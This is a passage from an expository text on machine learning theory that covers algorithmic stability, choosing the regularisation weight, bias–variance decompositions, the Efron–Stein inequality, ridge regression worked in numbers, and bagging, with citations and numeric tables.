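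Relative entropy is a penalty of a different kind. Here the algorithm starts from a collection of base predictors and returns a probability for each, and its loss is the average loss of a base predictor drawn with those probabilities. The penalty is λ times the relative entropy between the chosen probabilities p and fixed starting ones q, which is Σ p ln(p/q) for a finite collection. By Pinsker's inequality, the relative entropy between two distributions is at least half the square of the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Removing an example therefore changes the probabilities by at most M/(λn) in total, and Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that

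$$\beta\le\frac{M^2}{\lambda n} .$$

The number of base predictors does not appear and may be infinite.

### Does stability require training errors?

Bousquet and Elisseeff argue that a stable algorithm must depart substantially from empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and make a significant number of training errors, though no more than the noise in the data warrants. The lower complexity of the learned function compensates for the extra errors.

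Suppose an algorithm fits every possible sample exactly, with labels 0 and 1 and absolute error as the loss. Replacing the training example (x, 0) with (x, 1) must change the prediction at x from 0 to 1, so γ = 1. An algorithm with a small γ must therefore make errors on some samples, but it can still fit others exactly. For example, a linear support vector machine with λ = 1/2 has a γ of at most 2/n, yet when every input is 1 or −1 and equals its own label, it returns f(x) = x, which has zero hinge loss.

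In *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2009), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues proved that ERM is uniformly stable even without a penalty when the loss at each example is strongly convex in the weights. The loss then supplies the curvature that a penalty would otherwise add. Least squares without a penalty doesn't meet this condition when there are several weights, because changing w at right angles to x leaves the loss (w·x − y)² unchanged.

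### Choosing λ

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Regularization and Stability*, a chapter of their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, start from an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,R(A(S))=\mathbb{E}_S\,R_{\mathrm{emp}}(A(S))+\mathbb{E}_S\big[R(A(S))-R_{\mathrm{emp}}(A(S))\big] .$$

The last term is the expected gap, which equals on-average stability. Each part can then be bounded for a predictor with weights w, assuming that the loss is convex and that moving w by a distance d changes the loss by at most Ld. For kernel predictors, L = σκ.

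Let w* be any fixed weight vector of norm B. The algorithm's output ŵ minimises the penalised training loss, so

$$R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\hat w)\le R_{\mathrm{emp}}(\hat w)+\lambda\|\hat w\|^2\le R_{\mathrm{emp}}(w^*)+\lambda B^2 .$$

Since w* doesn't depend on the sample, the average of R_emp(w*) over samples is R(w*). The expected training loss is therefore at most R(w*) + λB². The authors bound the gap by 2L²/(λn), which gives

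$$\mathbb{E}_S\,R(\hat w)\le R(w^*)+\lambda B^2+\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n} .$$

Here the term λB² accounts for the worse fit and 2L²/(λn) accounts for instability. For L = B = 1 and n = 10,000, the two terms have the following values.

| λ | Worse fit | Instability | Bound on excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
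| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.102 |

The sum is smallest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

$$\lambda=\frac{L}{B}\sqrt{\frac2n},\qquad\text{where the bound on excess risk is}\qquad LB\sqrt{\frac8n} .$$

The textbook's instability term is twice what Bousquet and Elisseeff's argument gives, because the textbook's derivation uses the curvature at only one of the two minimisers. Using the curvature at both gives L²/(λn). The best λ is then 0.01, and the bound falls to 0.02.

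With either constant, the best λ is of order 1/√n, and so is γ. The 2002 bound stops being informative when γ is of this order, which is much larger than the 1/n that Bousquet and Elisseeff required of a "stable" algorithm. An algorithm with λ fixed at 0.1 would meet their requirement, but its bound on excess risk could never fall below 0.1. In *Fast Rates for Regularized Objectives*, Sridharan, Srebro and Shalev-Shwartz prove that the penalised objective of a support vector machine approaches its infinite-data value at the rate 1/n. That value still includes the penalty, so the fast rate for the objective doesn't carry over to the risk. In gradient descent, the number of training steps acts much like 1/λ.

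The same calculation works for a relative entropy penalty. With N base predictors and equal starting probabilities, the penalty on the best predictor is λ ln N instead of λB². Using γ ≤ 2M²/(λn) and optimising λ gives an excess risk of at most 2M√(2 ln N/n), or 0.11 for a million base predictors and 10,000 examples with M = 1. The capacity bound for finite classes also contains ln N, but here it comes from the penalty instead of from adding up failure probabilities.

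A smaller λ is sometimes better. If the loss is never negative and its slope changes by at most s per unit of distance, an example with a small loss must also have a small slope, so it has little influence on the solution. *Understanding Machine Learning* uses this to bound the expected gap by 48s/(λn) times the expected training loss, provided that λ is at least 2s/n. With λ = 48s/n, the expected risk is at most

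$$2\Big(R(w^*)+\frac{48\,sB^2}{n}\Big) .$$

If w* predicts perfectly, this bound falls as 1/n. For s = B = 1 and n = 10,000, it is 0.0096, about a third of the earlier bound. But if w* has a risk of 20%, the bound exceeds 40% and a heavier penalty is better.

This argument also covers ridge regression, without assuming bounded predictions. The textbook considers the case where the loss is half the squared error, targets lie between −1 and 1, and inputs have length at most 1. It shows that λ = ε/(3B²) and 150B²/ε² examples are enough to bring the expected risk within ε of the risk of the best predictor with norm at most B. For ε = 0.1 and B = 1, this gives λ ≈ 0.033 and 15,000 examples.

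In practice, nobody knows the norm of the best predictor in advance, and according to the textbook, users usually choose λ by comparing results on held-out data.

### The same balance at high confidence

These bounds concern the average over training samples. The best λ for a guarantee on a single sample depends on which high-probability bound is used to account for instability. In 2009 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used Markov's inequality, and their bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is close to 4LB/√(δn). This is 0.18 for δ = 0.05, L = B = 1 and n = 10,000, but it exceeds 1 at δ = 0.001. The λ that achieves the bound also depends on δ, so a user who wants more confidence has to train a different predictor.

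The 2002 tail bound depends much more weakly on δ, but its stability term is of order 1/(λ√n). Balancing that term against λ gives an excess risk of order n^(−1/4). The 2018 bound improved this to n^(−1/3), and in 2019 Feldman and Vondrák reached log(n/δ)/√n with λ = (log n)/√n, confirming a conjecture by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's 2026 bounds give √(ln(1/δ)/n) when λ is of the same order. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an excess risk of 0.01 requires 100 million examples at the rate n^(−1/4), a million at n^(−1/3) and 10,000 at n^(−1/2).

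### Is the cost of stability real?

The sum λB² + 2L²/(λn) is an upper bound, so it does not prove that stability must reduce accuracy. Chakraborty and colleagues instead treat stability as a constraint and prove lower bounds on the error of every estimator that satisfies it. They measure stability by how far the estimate itself moves.

A simple case shows why such bounds exist. Suppose an algorithm estimates the mean of data that lie between −1 and 1, and replacing one observation never moves its estimate by more than γ. Changing a sample of n values from all −1 to all 1 takes n replacements, so the two estimates differ by at most nγ. The true means behind these samples can be −1 and 1, which differ by 2. If γ = 1/n, at least one estimate is therefore wrong by one half or more, whatever the sample size. The ordinary average has γ = 2/n and estimates both means exactly.

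Chakraborty and colleagues find that worst-case and average-case stability limit accuracy to a similar degree when the data are bounded. When the data have heavy tails, requiring worst-case stability limits accuracy much more, because a single extreme value can change an average a lot.

### A penalty is not always a smaller class

The limited capacity of predictors with small norms can also explain why a penalty works for support vector machines. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues quote a uniform convergence bound for linear and kernel predictors with norm at most B, in which the largest gap is of order σκB√(ln(1/δ)/n) regardless of dimension. The balance gives the same rate. Bousquet and Elisseeff point to a practical advantage of stability bounds, which use λ directly. Users fix λ rather than the norm, so a capacity bound has to hold for every norm that training might produce.

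Some convex problems have no such capacity explanation. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the algorithm chooses a point w within distance 1 of the origin in a space with 2ⁿ coordinates. Each of the n training examples contains a target point and a list that switches each coordinate on or off with equal probability. The loss is the distance from w to the target, counting only the coordinates that are on. Suppose the target is always the origin, so w = 0 has zero loss. With probability above 63%, some coordinate is off in every training example. A point one unit along that coordinate then has an empirical risk of 0 but a risk of one half, and ERM may return it. Adding a small term to the loss makes ERM choose a bad point.

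Limiting the norm of w to some r does not solve this, because no single r works for every distribution. To guarantee a small excess risk, r has to shrink to zero when the target is at the origin, but approach 1 when the target is always a fixed point at distance 1. A penalty with λ of order 1/√n works for both distributions, because the loss is convex with L = 1 and the balance doesn't involve the dimension. The penalty helps here by making the algorithm stable, since uniform convergence fails even among points very close to the origin.

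### How far this resembles bias and variance

In both the fit–stability balance and the bias–variance tradeoff, one term grows with λ and another shrinks. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call their fit–stability balance "quite similar" to the tradeoff between a class's approximation error and its complexity. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) makes the comparison with bias more explicit. It defines "regularization bias" as the penalised risk of the predictor that would minimise the penalised loss with unlimited data, minus the risk of the best unpenalised predictor. This bias is at most of order λ, and the remaining estimation error is of order 1/λ.

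However, λB² and 2L²/(λn) are only bounds on two quantities, while the bias–variance decomposition for squared loss is an exact equation. The two quantities also differ from squared bias and variance. The first is the training loss minus the risk of w*, which can be negative, as it is for Bishop's ninth-order polynomial, while a squared bias can't be.

The bounds can also suggest a tradeoff that doesn't exist. Suppose an algorithm predicts a single number under absolute error and every target is 1. For any λ up to 1/2, the minimiser of |w − 1| + λw² is exactly 1. The excess risk and the gap are therefore zero over this range, although the bound with L = B = 1 falls and then rises as λ grows. To know whether a penalty lowers variance and raises bias, we have to calculate both, and for ridge regression we can do this exactly.

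## What stability says about variance and bias

For squared error, bias and variance have exact definitions, so we can compare them directly with stability. Stability limits variance, but guaranteeing a useful bound on variance requires much more stability than guaranteeing a small generalisation gap. Stability alone does not limit bias.

### The decomposition for squared error

Machine learning took its standard account of bias and variance from Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Fix an input x, and let m(x) be the mean of the targets that occur there. Write f_S(x) for the prediction at x after training on the sample S, and f̄(x) for the average of this prediction over all samples of size n. For a new target y at x,

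$$\mathbb{E}_{S,y}\big(y-f_S(x)\big)^2=\mathbb{E}_y\big(y-m(x)\big)^2+\big(\bar f(x)-m(x)\big)^2+\mathbb{E}_S\big(f_S(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2 .$$

To prove this, we split the error into the terms y − m(x), m(x) − f̄(x) and f̄(x) − f_S(x), and expand the square of their sum. The middle term is constant, and the other two are independent with mean zero, so the cross products average to zero.

The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. No predictor can remove the noise, because m(x) is the best prediction under squared error. The squared bias plus the variance, averaged over inputs, is therefore the expected excess risk over the best predictor of any kind.

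Geman and colleagues illustrate bias and variance with 100 noisy observations of a smooth curve at evenly spaced inputs. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Joining the observations with straight lines gives a predictor with no bias at those inputs, but its variance there equals the noise variance, 0.04. A function chosen before seeing the data has no variance, though it will probably have a large bias. Averaging the k nearest observations divides the variance by k but flattens the curve's peaks and valleys, which adds bias.

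### Why other losses have no agreed version

Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* extends the definitions by replacing f̄(x) with a "main prediction", the one with the lowest average loss relative to the predictions from all training samples. This is the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error and the most frequent label for 0-1 loss. Bias is the loss of the main prediction relative to the best prediction, and variance is the average loss of the individual predictions relative to the main prediction.

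Under 0-1 loss, bias and variance no longer add up to the error. Suppose the right label at x is always 1, and a learner predicts 1 for 40% of training sets. Its main prediction is 0, so its bias is 1 and its variance is 0.4. But its error is 0.6, which is the bias minus the variance. If it predicted 1 for 49% of training sets, its variance would rise to 0.49 and its error would fall to 0.51. Domingos thinks this helps explain why very unstable methods, such as decision trees, can classify well.

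Absolute error causes a different problem, because the size of a predictor's bias doesn't determine how much error that bias causes. *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions* (James, 2003) illustrates this with a target that is 0 with probability a/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 otherwise. For any a between 0 and 2, the best prediction is the median, 1, so a predictor that always answers 2 has a bias of 1. Its excess risk is a/2, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

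James therefore separates the variability of a prediction from its "variance effect", the change in error that the variability causes. The two are equal under squared error. Across six datasets, he found a median correlation of 81% between them, which suggests that they often rise and fall together in practice even though no theorem connects them.

In *Bias-variance decompositions*, Heskes (2025) calls a decomposition clean if the noise doesn't depend on the predictions, the variance doesn't depend on the targets, the bias depends only on one central value of the predictions and one of the targets, and the three add up to the expected loss. He proved that, among continuous losses that equal zero only for a perfect prediction, only Bregman divergences have a clean decomposition, possibly after an invertible change of variables. Absolute error and 0-1 loss are not in this class, so no definitions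 of bias and variance could give them a clean decomposition.

The cross-entropy loss, which scores predicted probabilities by their logarithms, does qualify, but its central prediction is the normalised geometric mean of the predictions instead of their ordinary average. If half of the training samples lead to a probability of 0.5 and half to 0.9, the central prediction is 0.75, whereas the ordinary average is 0.7. From here on, variance means the squared-error variance of the prediction at a fixed input, which is well defined whatever loss the algorithm used in training.

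### How stability limits variance

The Efron–Stein inequality gave a useless limit on the variance of the generalisation gap in an earlier example, but it is much more informative about the prediction itself. For an algorithm that ignores the order of its examples, let τ be the root mean square change in the prediction at x when a fresh draw replaces one example:

$$\tau^2=\mathbb{E}_{S,z_i'}\big(f_S(x)-f_{S^{(i)}}(x)\big)^2 .$$

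The inequality then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}_S\,f_S(x)\;\le\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{S,z_i'}\big(f_S(x)-f_{S^{(i)}}(x)\big)^2=\frac n2\,\tau^2 .$$

For the proof, suppose that we learn the examples one at a time and update our expectation of f_S(x) after each. The n updates add up to f_S(x) − f̄(x). Each update has mean zero given the examples already known, so the updates are uncorrelated and the variance of f_S(x) is the sum of their mean squares. The i-th update is the average, over the examples still unknown, of the difference between f_S(x) and its mean over zᵢ alone. Averaging never increases a mean square, so the mean square of the update is at most the average variance of f_S(x) when only zᵢ varies. The mean squared difference between two independent draws of any quantity is twice its variance, so this average variance is τ²/2.

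Steele (1986), in *An Efron-Stein Inequality for Nonsymmetric Statistics*, proved the Efron-Stein inequality for any function of n independent draws from one distribution. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Efron-Stein Inequality* contains a computer-checked proof and credits Efron and Stein with an earlier version for functions that don't depend on the order of the draws.

The inequality holds with equality for the sample mean. If the targets have variance σ², replacing one with an independent draw changes the mean by the difference between the two values, divided by n. The mean square of this change is 2σ²/n². Multiplying by n/2 gives σ²/n, which is the variance of the mean.

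Uniform stability is a worst-case condition, so it gives a slightly better constant. Suppose that replacing one example never moves the prediction at x by more than c. When only zᵢ varies, the prediction stays within an interval of length c, and any quantity confined to such an interval has variance at most c²/4. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}_S\,f_S(x)\le\frac{nc^2}{4} .$$

The share of heads in n fair coin flips has c = 1/n and variance 1/(4n), so this bound can't be improved either.

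The table compares this limit with the limit on the expected gap for n = 10,000, using absolute error as the loss. This loss changes by at most c if the bound c holds at every input.

| Largest change in a prediction, c | Limit on the expected gap | Limit on the standard deviation of a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n = 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 1/√n = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

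The bottom right entry is uninformative if predictions lie between 0 and 1, because their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. Stability of order 1/√n therefore guarantees a small expected gap but gives no useful bound on the variance. For example, the coin-flip predictor described earlier, whose output depends on the surplus of heads over tails in the training data, has c = 1/√n. Its prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.36 for large n, although its risk equals its empirical risk on every sample. The papers of 2018 to 2026 removed a factor of √n from the bounds on the gap, but that factor cannot be removed from a bound on how much the prediction varies.

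In regularised learning with a general convex loss, the stability bound on variance can be much larger than the bound on excess risk. If the loss has slope at most 1 and κ = 1, replacing an example moves each prediction by at most 1/(λn), so the variance is at most 1/(4λ²n). For n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, the weight that balances fit against stability, this bound is 0.25, while the expected excess risk over the best predictor of norm at most 1 is at most 0.02. Both bounds can hold because predictors that differ a great deal can have almost the same risk.

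### Low variance without stability, and the reverse

A predictor that ignores its training data has c = 0 and no variance, but its bias can be as large as the range of the targets allows. Even perfect stability therefore does not guarantee a small risk.

Low variance also does not guarantee uniform stability. Suppose a rule predicts 0 everywhere unless its training data include one particular example, in which case it predicts 1 everywhere. If that example has a probability of one in a billion, about one in a million samples of size n = 1,000 will contain it. The variance of the prediction is then about 0.000001, but c = 1, because replacing a single training example can change every prediction from 0 to 1.

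This rule fails only because uniform stability is a worst-case condition. For the mean square change τ, low variance does imply a form of stability. As the proof above showed, τ²/2 is the average variance of the prediction when only one example varies, and this can't exceed the variance when all of them vary. Combining this with the Efron–Stein inequality gives

$$\frac{\tau^2}{2}\;\le\;\mathrm{Var}_S\,f_S(x)\;\le\;\frac{n\tau^2}{2} .$$

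Bousquet and Elisseeff informally equated low variance with high stability. This is correct up to a factor of n if we measure stability in mean square at a fixed input.

Both ends of this range occur. The sample mean is at the upper end, because the effects of its n examples accumulate. A rule that predicts 1 if the sample contains an odd number of heads and 0 otherwise is at the lower end. For fair flips, its variance is 1/4, and replacing one flip changes the prediction half the time, so τ² = 1/2. Replacing all n flips also changes the prediction half the time, so it has no more effect than replacing one.

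Some authors use "stability" to mean low variance. In *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, Turney describes using decision trees to predict low yield in a factory. The process engineers lost confidence when different batches of data from the same process produced radically different trees, even if the trees were accurate. Turney therefore defined stability as the probability that two classifiers, trained on independent samples, agree on a random input. With labels 0 and 1, the probability of agreement at a given input is 1 minus twice the variance. Turney's stability measures the effect of replacing the whole sample, so it can be low even for algorithms that are uniformly stable with γ of order 1/√n.

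Turney also recommends testing agreement on inputs spread evenly over all combinations of attributes, instead of on typical data. Two trees may rely on different attributes that are highly correlated in the factory's data. They would then make the same prediction for almost every real example, even though engineers would infer different causes from them.

None of these relations guarantees a small generalisation gap. The memorising rule, for example, has zero variance at every fixed input but a gap of p. To connect variance with the gap, we have to look at predictions at the training inputs.

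### Ridge regression in numbers

We can calculate everything exactly for ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖² to the average squared error. We use n = 200 examples with d = 50 features, and fix the inputs so that the features are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1 (an orthonormal design). Each target is w*·x plus independent noise of variance 1, where the true weight vector w* has norm 1. New data consist of fresh targets at the same 200 inputs.

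Least squares without a penalty estimates w* with an error e, whose 50 coordinates have mean zero and variance 1/200 each. With this design, the penalty simply divides the whole estimate by 1 + λ:

$$\hat w=\frac{w^*+e}{1+\lambda} .$$

The average squared difference between two predictors over the 200 inputs equals the squared distance between their weight vectors. Hence

$$\text{squared bias}=\Big(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\Big)^2,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{0.25}{(1+\lambda)^2} .$$

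To find the gap, let yᵢ be a training target, ŷᵢ the fitted value at the same input and y′ᵢ a fresh target there. The two targets have the same distribution, but only yᵢ influenced the fit. Multiplying out the squares leaves

$$\mathbb{E}(y_i'-\hat y_i)^2-\mathbb{E}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\,y_i\hat y_i-2\,\mathbb{E}\,y_i'\hat y_i=2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i) .$$

The expected gap is therefore twice the average covariance between the fitted and observed values. Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, explains that training error tends to be too low because the same data are used to fit and check the model. The covariance measures the size of this effect. Efron named the gap "optimism", according to the University of Michigan's *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning*.

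Mallows's Cp, a correction used since the 1970s, applies the formula to least squares. There the covariances add up to d times the noise variance, so the expected gap is 2d/n times the noise variance, and Cp adds this amount to the training error. Efron (2004), in *The estimation of prediction error*, groups Cp with Akaike's information criterion and Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which also depend on the covariance between data points and their predictions.

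The covariance formula also gives the on-average stability, which equals the expected gap by the renaming argument. Here, on-average stability is the expected change in the loss at yᵢ when a fresh target replaces it in training. For ridge regression, raising yᵢ by t raises ŷᵢ by hᵢt for some fixed number hᵢ, so the covariance of yᵢ and ŷᵢ is hᵢ times the noise variance. The average hᵢ is d/(n(1 + λ)) = 0.25/(1 + λ), and the covariance formula then gives an expected gap of 0.5/(1 + λ).

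| λ | Average effect of a target on its own fitted value | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk | Expected training error | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 1.063 | 0.25 |

A heavier penalty always makes the fit more stable and the gap smaller. But the excess risk is lowest at λ = 0.25, which equals d/n times the noise variance divided by ‖w*‖². Increasing λ up to that value improves accuracy because variance falls faster than squared bias rises, but increasing it further makes the fit less accurate even as it becomes more stable. As λ grows without limit, the gap falls to zero and the excess risk rises to 1, so choosing λ to minimise the gap would mean predicting zero everywhere.

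The table also shows two ways to split the same risk. In the three rows, noise, squared bias and variance add up to 1.25, 1.20 and 1.313, and so do training error and gap. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.25, the variance and the gap fall by similar amounts (0.09 and 0.10), and the squared bias and the training error rise by similar amounts (0.04 and 0.05).

If the noise were normally distributed, uniform stability would show none of this. A single target could be arbitrarily large and move the fit arbitrarily far, so γ would be infinite for every λ. The mean square change gives the variance exactly, because the predictions are linear in the targets and the Efron–Stein inequality is an equality for linear functions.

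With fixed inputs, low variance implies a small expected gap. A covariance is never larger than the product of the two variables' standard deviations, so the expected gap is at most twice the noise's standard deviation times the square root of the average variance. In the table this bound is 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, twice the actual gap in each row. The memorising rule satisfies the bound because it returns the stored label at each training input, so its prediction there varies as much as the label does.

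Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, prove that both the bias and the variance of least squares rise when predictions are made at new, random inputs instead of the fixed training inputs. For normally distributed inputs and the same d and n, the variance at λ = 0 rises from 0.25 to 50/149, or about 0.34. For ridge regression with a heavy penalty, however, they found to their surprise that the variance is smaller with random inputs than with fixed ones.

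### What it costs to require stability

The degree of stability in ridge regression can be set within the method. Chakraborty and colleagues instead impose a limit from outside and find the lowest squared error that any estimator can guarantee within it. In their worst-case version, replacing one data point must never move the estimate by more than c. Their average-case version limits the average distance between two estimates, each computed with one randomly chosen point left out of a dataset of n + 1 points, and the limit must hold for the worst such dataset.

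For the mean of data between −1 and 1, they calculate the worst-case answer exactly. The lowest guaranteed mean squared error is

$$\max\Big\{\Big(1-\frac{nc}{2}\Big)^2,\;\frac{1}{(\sqrt n+1)^2}\Big\}\qquad\text{for } c\le\frac2n .$$

The sample mean has c = 2/n. With 10,000 observations and this value of c, the lowest possible error is 0.0001. Reducing c by 10% raises it to 0.01, a hundred times as much, and halving c raises it to 0.25. The best estimator under these tighter limits is the sample mean multiplied by nc/2. When c is reduced by 10% and every observation equals 1, this estimator returns 0.9, so all of its error is bias.

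The average-case limit starts to matter only when c falls below about 1/n, half the worst-case threshold. Requiring a small fraction δ more stability than the threshold then adds squared error of order δ³, compared with δ² for the worst-case limit, once δ is large enough for the added error to exceed the ordinary sampling error. Chakraborty and colleagues achieve the δ³ rate by shrinking small sample means fully and large ones less, because shrinking all of them by the same fraction would create too much bias when the mean is large.

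For other tasks, the two kinds of stability can increase the error by very different amounts. Up to constants and logarithms, the table gives the lowest error possible with no stability requirement, and how far one data point must be able to move the estimate to reach that error.

| Task | Squared error without a limit | c needed, worst case | c needed, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of bounded data | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
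| Mean of data with mean square at most 1 | 1/n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Mean with at most s nonzero coordinates out of d | s log d/n | √s/n | √s/n |
| Value at one point of a curve with limited slope | n^(−2/3) | n^(−2/3) | 1/n |

In the second task a few observations can be extremely large. The best estimator under the worst-case limit replaces any observation larger than nc/2 in absolute value with zero, then averages all n values. This creates a bias of up to 2/(nc). For the squared bias to be no larger than 1/n, c has to be of order 1/√n. The variance is still at most 1/n, because very large observations are rare. The bound nc²/4 doesn't reflect this, since it equals 1 at c = 2/√n.

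Estimating a curve at one point is similar, because only nearby examples count. With n random inputs, the best predictor averages the roughly n^(2/3) examples closest to the point. Each of these has an influence of about n^(−2/3) and the rest have none, so the average influence over the whole sample is about 1/n. If the worst-case influence were also limited to 1/n, no estimator could guarantee an error that shrinks as n grows.

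A sparse estimate of a mean can be stable, even though sparsity makes the lasso unstable. In the third task, Chakraborty and colleagues use an estimator that sorts the coordinates of the sample mean by size, shrinks the s largest toward zero by the size of the (s + 1)-th, and sets the rest to zero. A coordinate's estimate is therefore close to zero when that coordinate enters or leaves the top s, so the estimates don't jump.

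### How much bias an accurate predictor needs

Geman and colleagues argued that, in complex problems, a method needs built-in assumptions to keep variance low, and that these usually introduce bias. The success of very large neural networks has led some researchers to question whether this tradeoff is real. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2020) address this question in *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off* with inequalities that hold for every method, including very large networks.

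Their argument compares two possible truths, under which the data have distributions P and Q. An estimator with little bias must give different answers on average under the two. If P and Q are hard to tell apart, the estimator can do this only by reacting strongly to small differences in the data, which makes its variance large. For any estimate X,

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_PX-\mathbb{E}_QX\big)^2\le\chi^2(Q,P)\,\mathrm{Var}_P(X),$$

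where χ²(Q, P) is the variance, under P, of the ratio of the two probability densities. The proof writes the difference in means as the covariance under P between X and this ratio, and then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Suppose that the data are n normal observations with variance 1, and that the unknown mean is one of two values a distance Δ apart. Then χ² = exp(nΔ²) − 1. If the bias is at most b under both values, and 2b is less than Δ, the average estimates differ by at least Δ − 2b and

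$$\mathrm{Var}_P(X)\ge\frac{(\Delta-2b)^2}{e^{n\Delta^2}-1} .$$

With Δ = 1/√n and b = Δ/4, the variance is at least 0.145/n. Setting b = 0 and letting Δ shrink to zero raises this lower bound to 1/n, the variance of the sample mean. The sample mean is also unbiased, so there is little tension between bias and variance in this problem.

Estimating a whole curve is different, since there may be no observation at the point of interest and every method has to rely on neighbouring ones. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber use an idealised version of regression in which the data are a continuous noisy signal. For curves with limited slope, they prove that any method whose largest possible bias b is below 1 satisfies

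$$b\,V\ge\frac Cn ,$$

where V is its largest possible variance and the constant C depends on the limit on the slope and size of the curve. Halving b therefore doubles the lower limit on V. A simple local average attains this order. If it extends a distance h to each side, its bias is at most of order h and its variance is 1/(2nh).

These results don't require bias to be related to the number of parameters. In double descent, adding parameters to a very large model can reduce its error, so the parameter count is a poor guide to bias or variance there. The inequality still holds for the trained model, but it doesn't determine how much of a particular network's error comes from bias and how much from variance.

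The best methods do not always balance squared bias against variance, either. When most coordinates of a long vector are zero, Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber find that an estimator can reach the best possible error rate with a variance of smaller order than its squared bias. But if the squared bias falls below a certain constant times the best rate, the variance must exceed that rate by a factor that is a power of n. The later *Lower bounds for the trade-off between bias and mean absolute deviation (2023)* describes such problems as driven by the worst-case bias.

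Combined with the Efron–Stein inequality, a lower limit on variance is also a lower limit on sensitivity to single examples. Since V is at most nτ²/2 for the largest τ, that τ must be at least √(2V/n). If the bound bV ≥ C/n carries over from the continuous signal to regression with n random examples, then

$$\tau\ge\frac1n\sqrt{\frac{2C}{b}} .$$

At the best balance between bias and variance, b is of order n^(−1/3) and τ must be at least of order n^(−5/6). The local average again has a τ of this order. About one example in n^(1/3) is close enough to the point to affect the prediction, and replacing such an example moves the prediction by about n^(−2/3). A method whose τ is much smaller than n^(−5/6) for every curve with limited slope must have a larger bias on at least one of those curves.

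## Bagging: making an unstable algorithm stable by averaging

Bagging runs an algorithm many times on random samples of the training data and averages the resulting predictors. Unlike a penalty, which also makes an algorithm more stable, bagging doesn't change what the algorithm minimises. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced the method, whose name is short for "bootstrap aggregating". Each run trains on n random draws, with replacement, from the n training examples, so some examples appear several times and about 37% don't appear. A common variant, subbagging, draws m < n examples without replacement. For classification, the predictors usually vote.

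### Why averaging can help

Breiman starts from an ideal case in which we can train on many independent samples of size n. Averaging the resulting predictions gives f̄(x), the average prediction in the bias–variance decomposition, which removes the variance and leaves the bias unchanged. In practice we have only one sample, so bagging approximates the ideal by resampling from it. This may not reduce the variance at all. For example, if an algorithm predicts the mean of its training targets, its average prediction over all possible resamples is the mean of the original sample, which is what it predicts without bagging.

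Whether bagging helps therefore depends on how the algorithm responds to changes in its data. In *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, Breiman (1996) calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the predictors. Decision trees, which classify an input by a sequence of questions about its features, are unstable because changing a few examples can change an early question and everything that follows from it. Nearest-neighbour rules are stable. Breiman bagged both on the same data, with 50 resamples for trees and 100 for nearest neighbours, and averaged the test errors over 100 random splits into training and test data.

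| Dataset | Single tree | Bagged trees | Nearest neighbour | Bagged nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (simulated) | 29.1% | 19.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 23.6% | 30.1% | 30.1% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 23.9% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Ionosphere | 11.2% | 7.9% | 36.5% | 36.5% |

A bootstrap resample contains any given training example with probability 0.632. Bagging can change a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction for a new point only if the point's nearest neighbour is missing from at least half of the resamples. With 100 resamples, the chance of that is below 1%.

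Bagging can also increase error. In a simulation with 60 examples and 30 variables, Breiman bagged a regression method that adds variables one at a time. Bagging could reduce the error when the model had few variables, since small changes in the data then changed which variables were included. Regression on nearly all the variables is fairly stable, and bagging increased its error.

Voting can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the label at x is 1 with probability 0.9, and a classifier predicts 1 for 60% of training samples. A single classifier is right 58% of the time, while a majority vote over many independent samples is right 90% of the time. If the classifier predicts 1 for only 40% of samples, it is right 42% of the time and the vote is right only 10% of the time.

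In *Arcing Classifiers*, Breiman (1998) measured bagging's effect on bias and variance, using his own definitions for classification. Variance is the avoidable error on inputs where the most common prediction is the best label, and bias is the avoidable error on all other inputs. On four simulated problems with 300 training examples, bagging reduced the variance of single trees from between 14.1 and 20.9 percentage points to between 5.0 and 8.6. The single trees' biases were at most 1.7 points and fell by at most 0.3. The definitions partly favour this result, because a vote over trees trained on independent samples always has zero variance under them. That ideal vote raised the bias in all four problems, in one case from 1.5 to 3.4 points.

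### Stability of randomised algorithms

Bousquet and Elisseeff mentioned bagging in 2002 as a way to reduce variance without altering bias, and noted that few quantitative results linked stability to error on new data. Their own theorems covered only deterministic algorithms, whereas bagging resamples the data at random.

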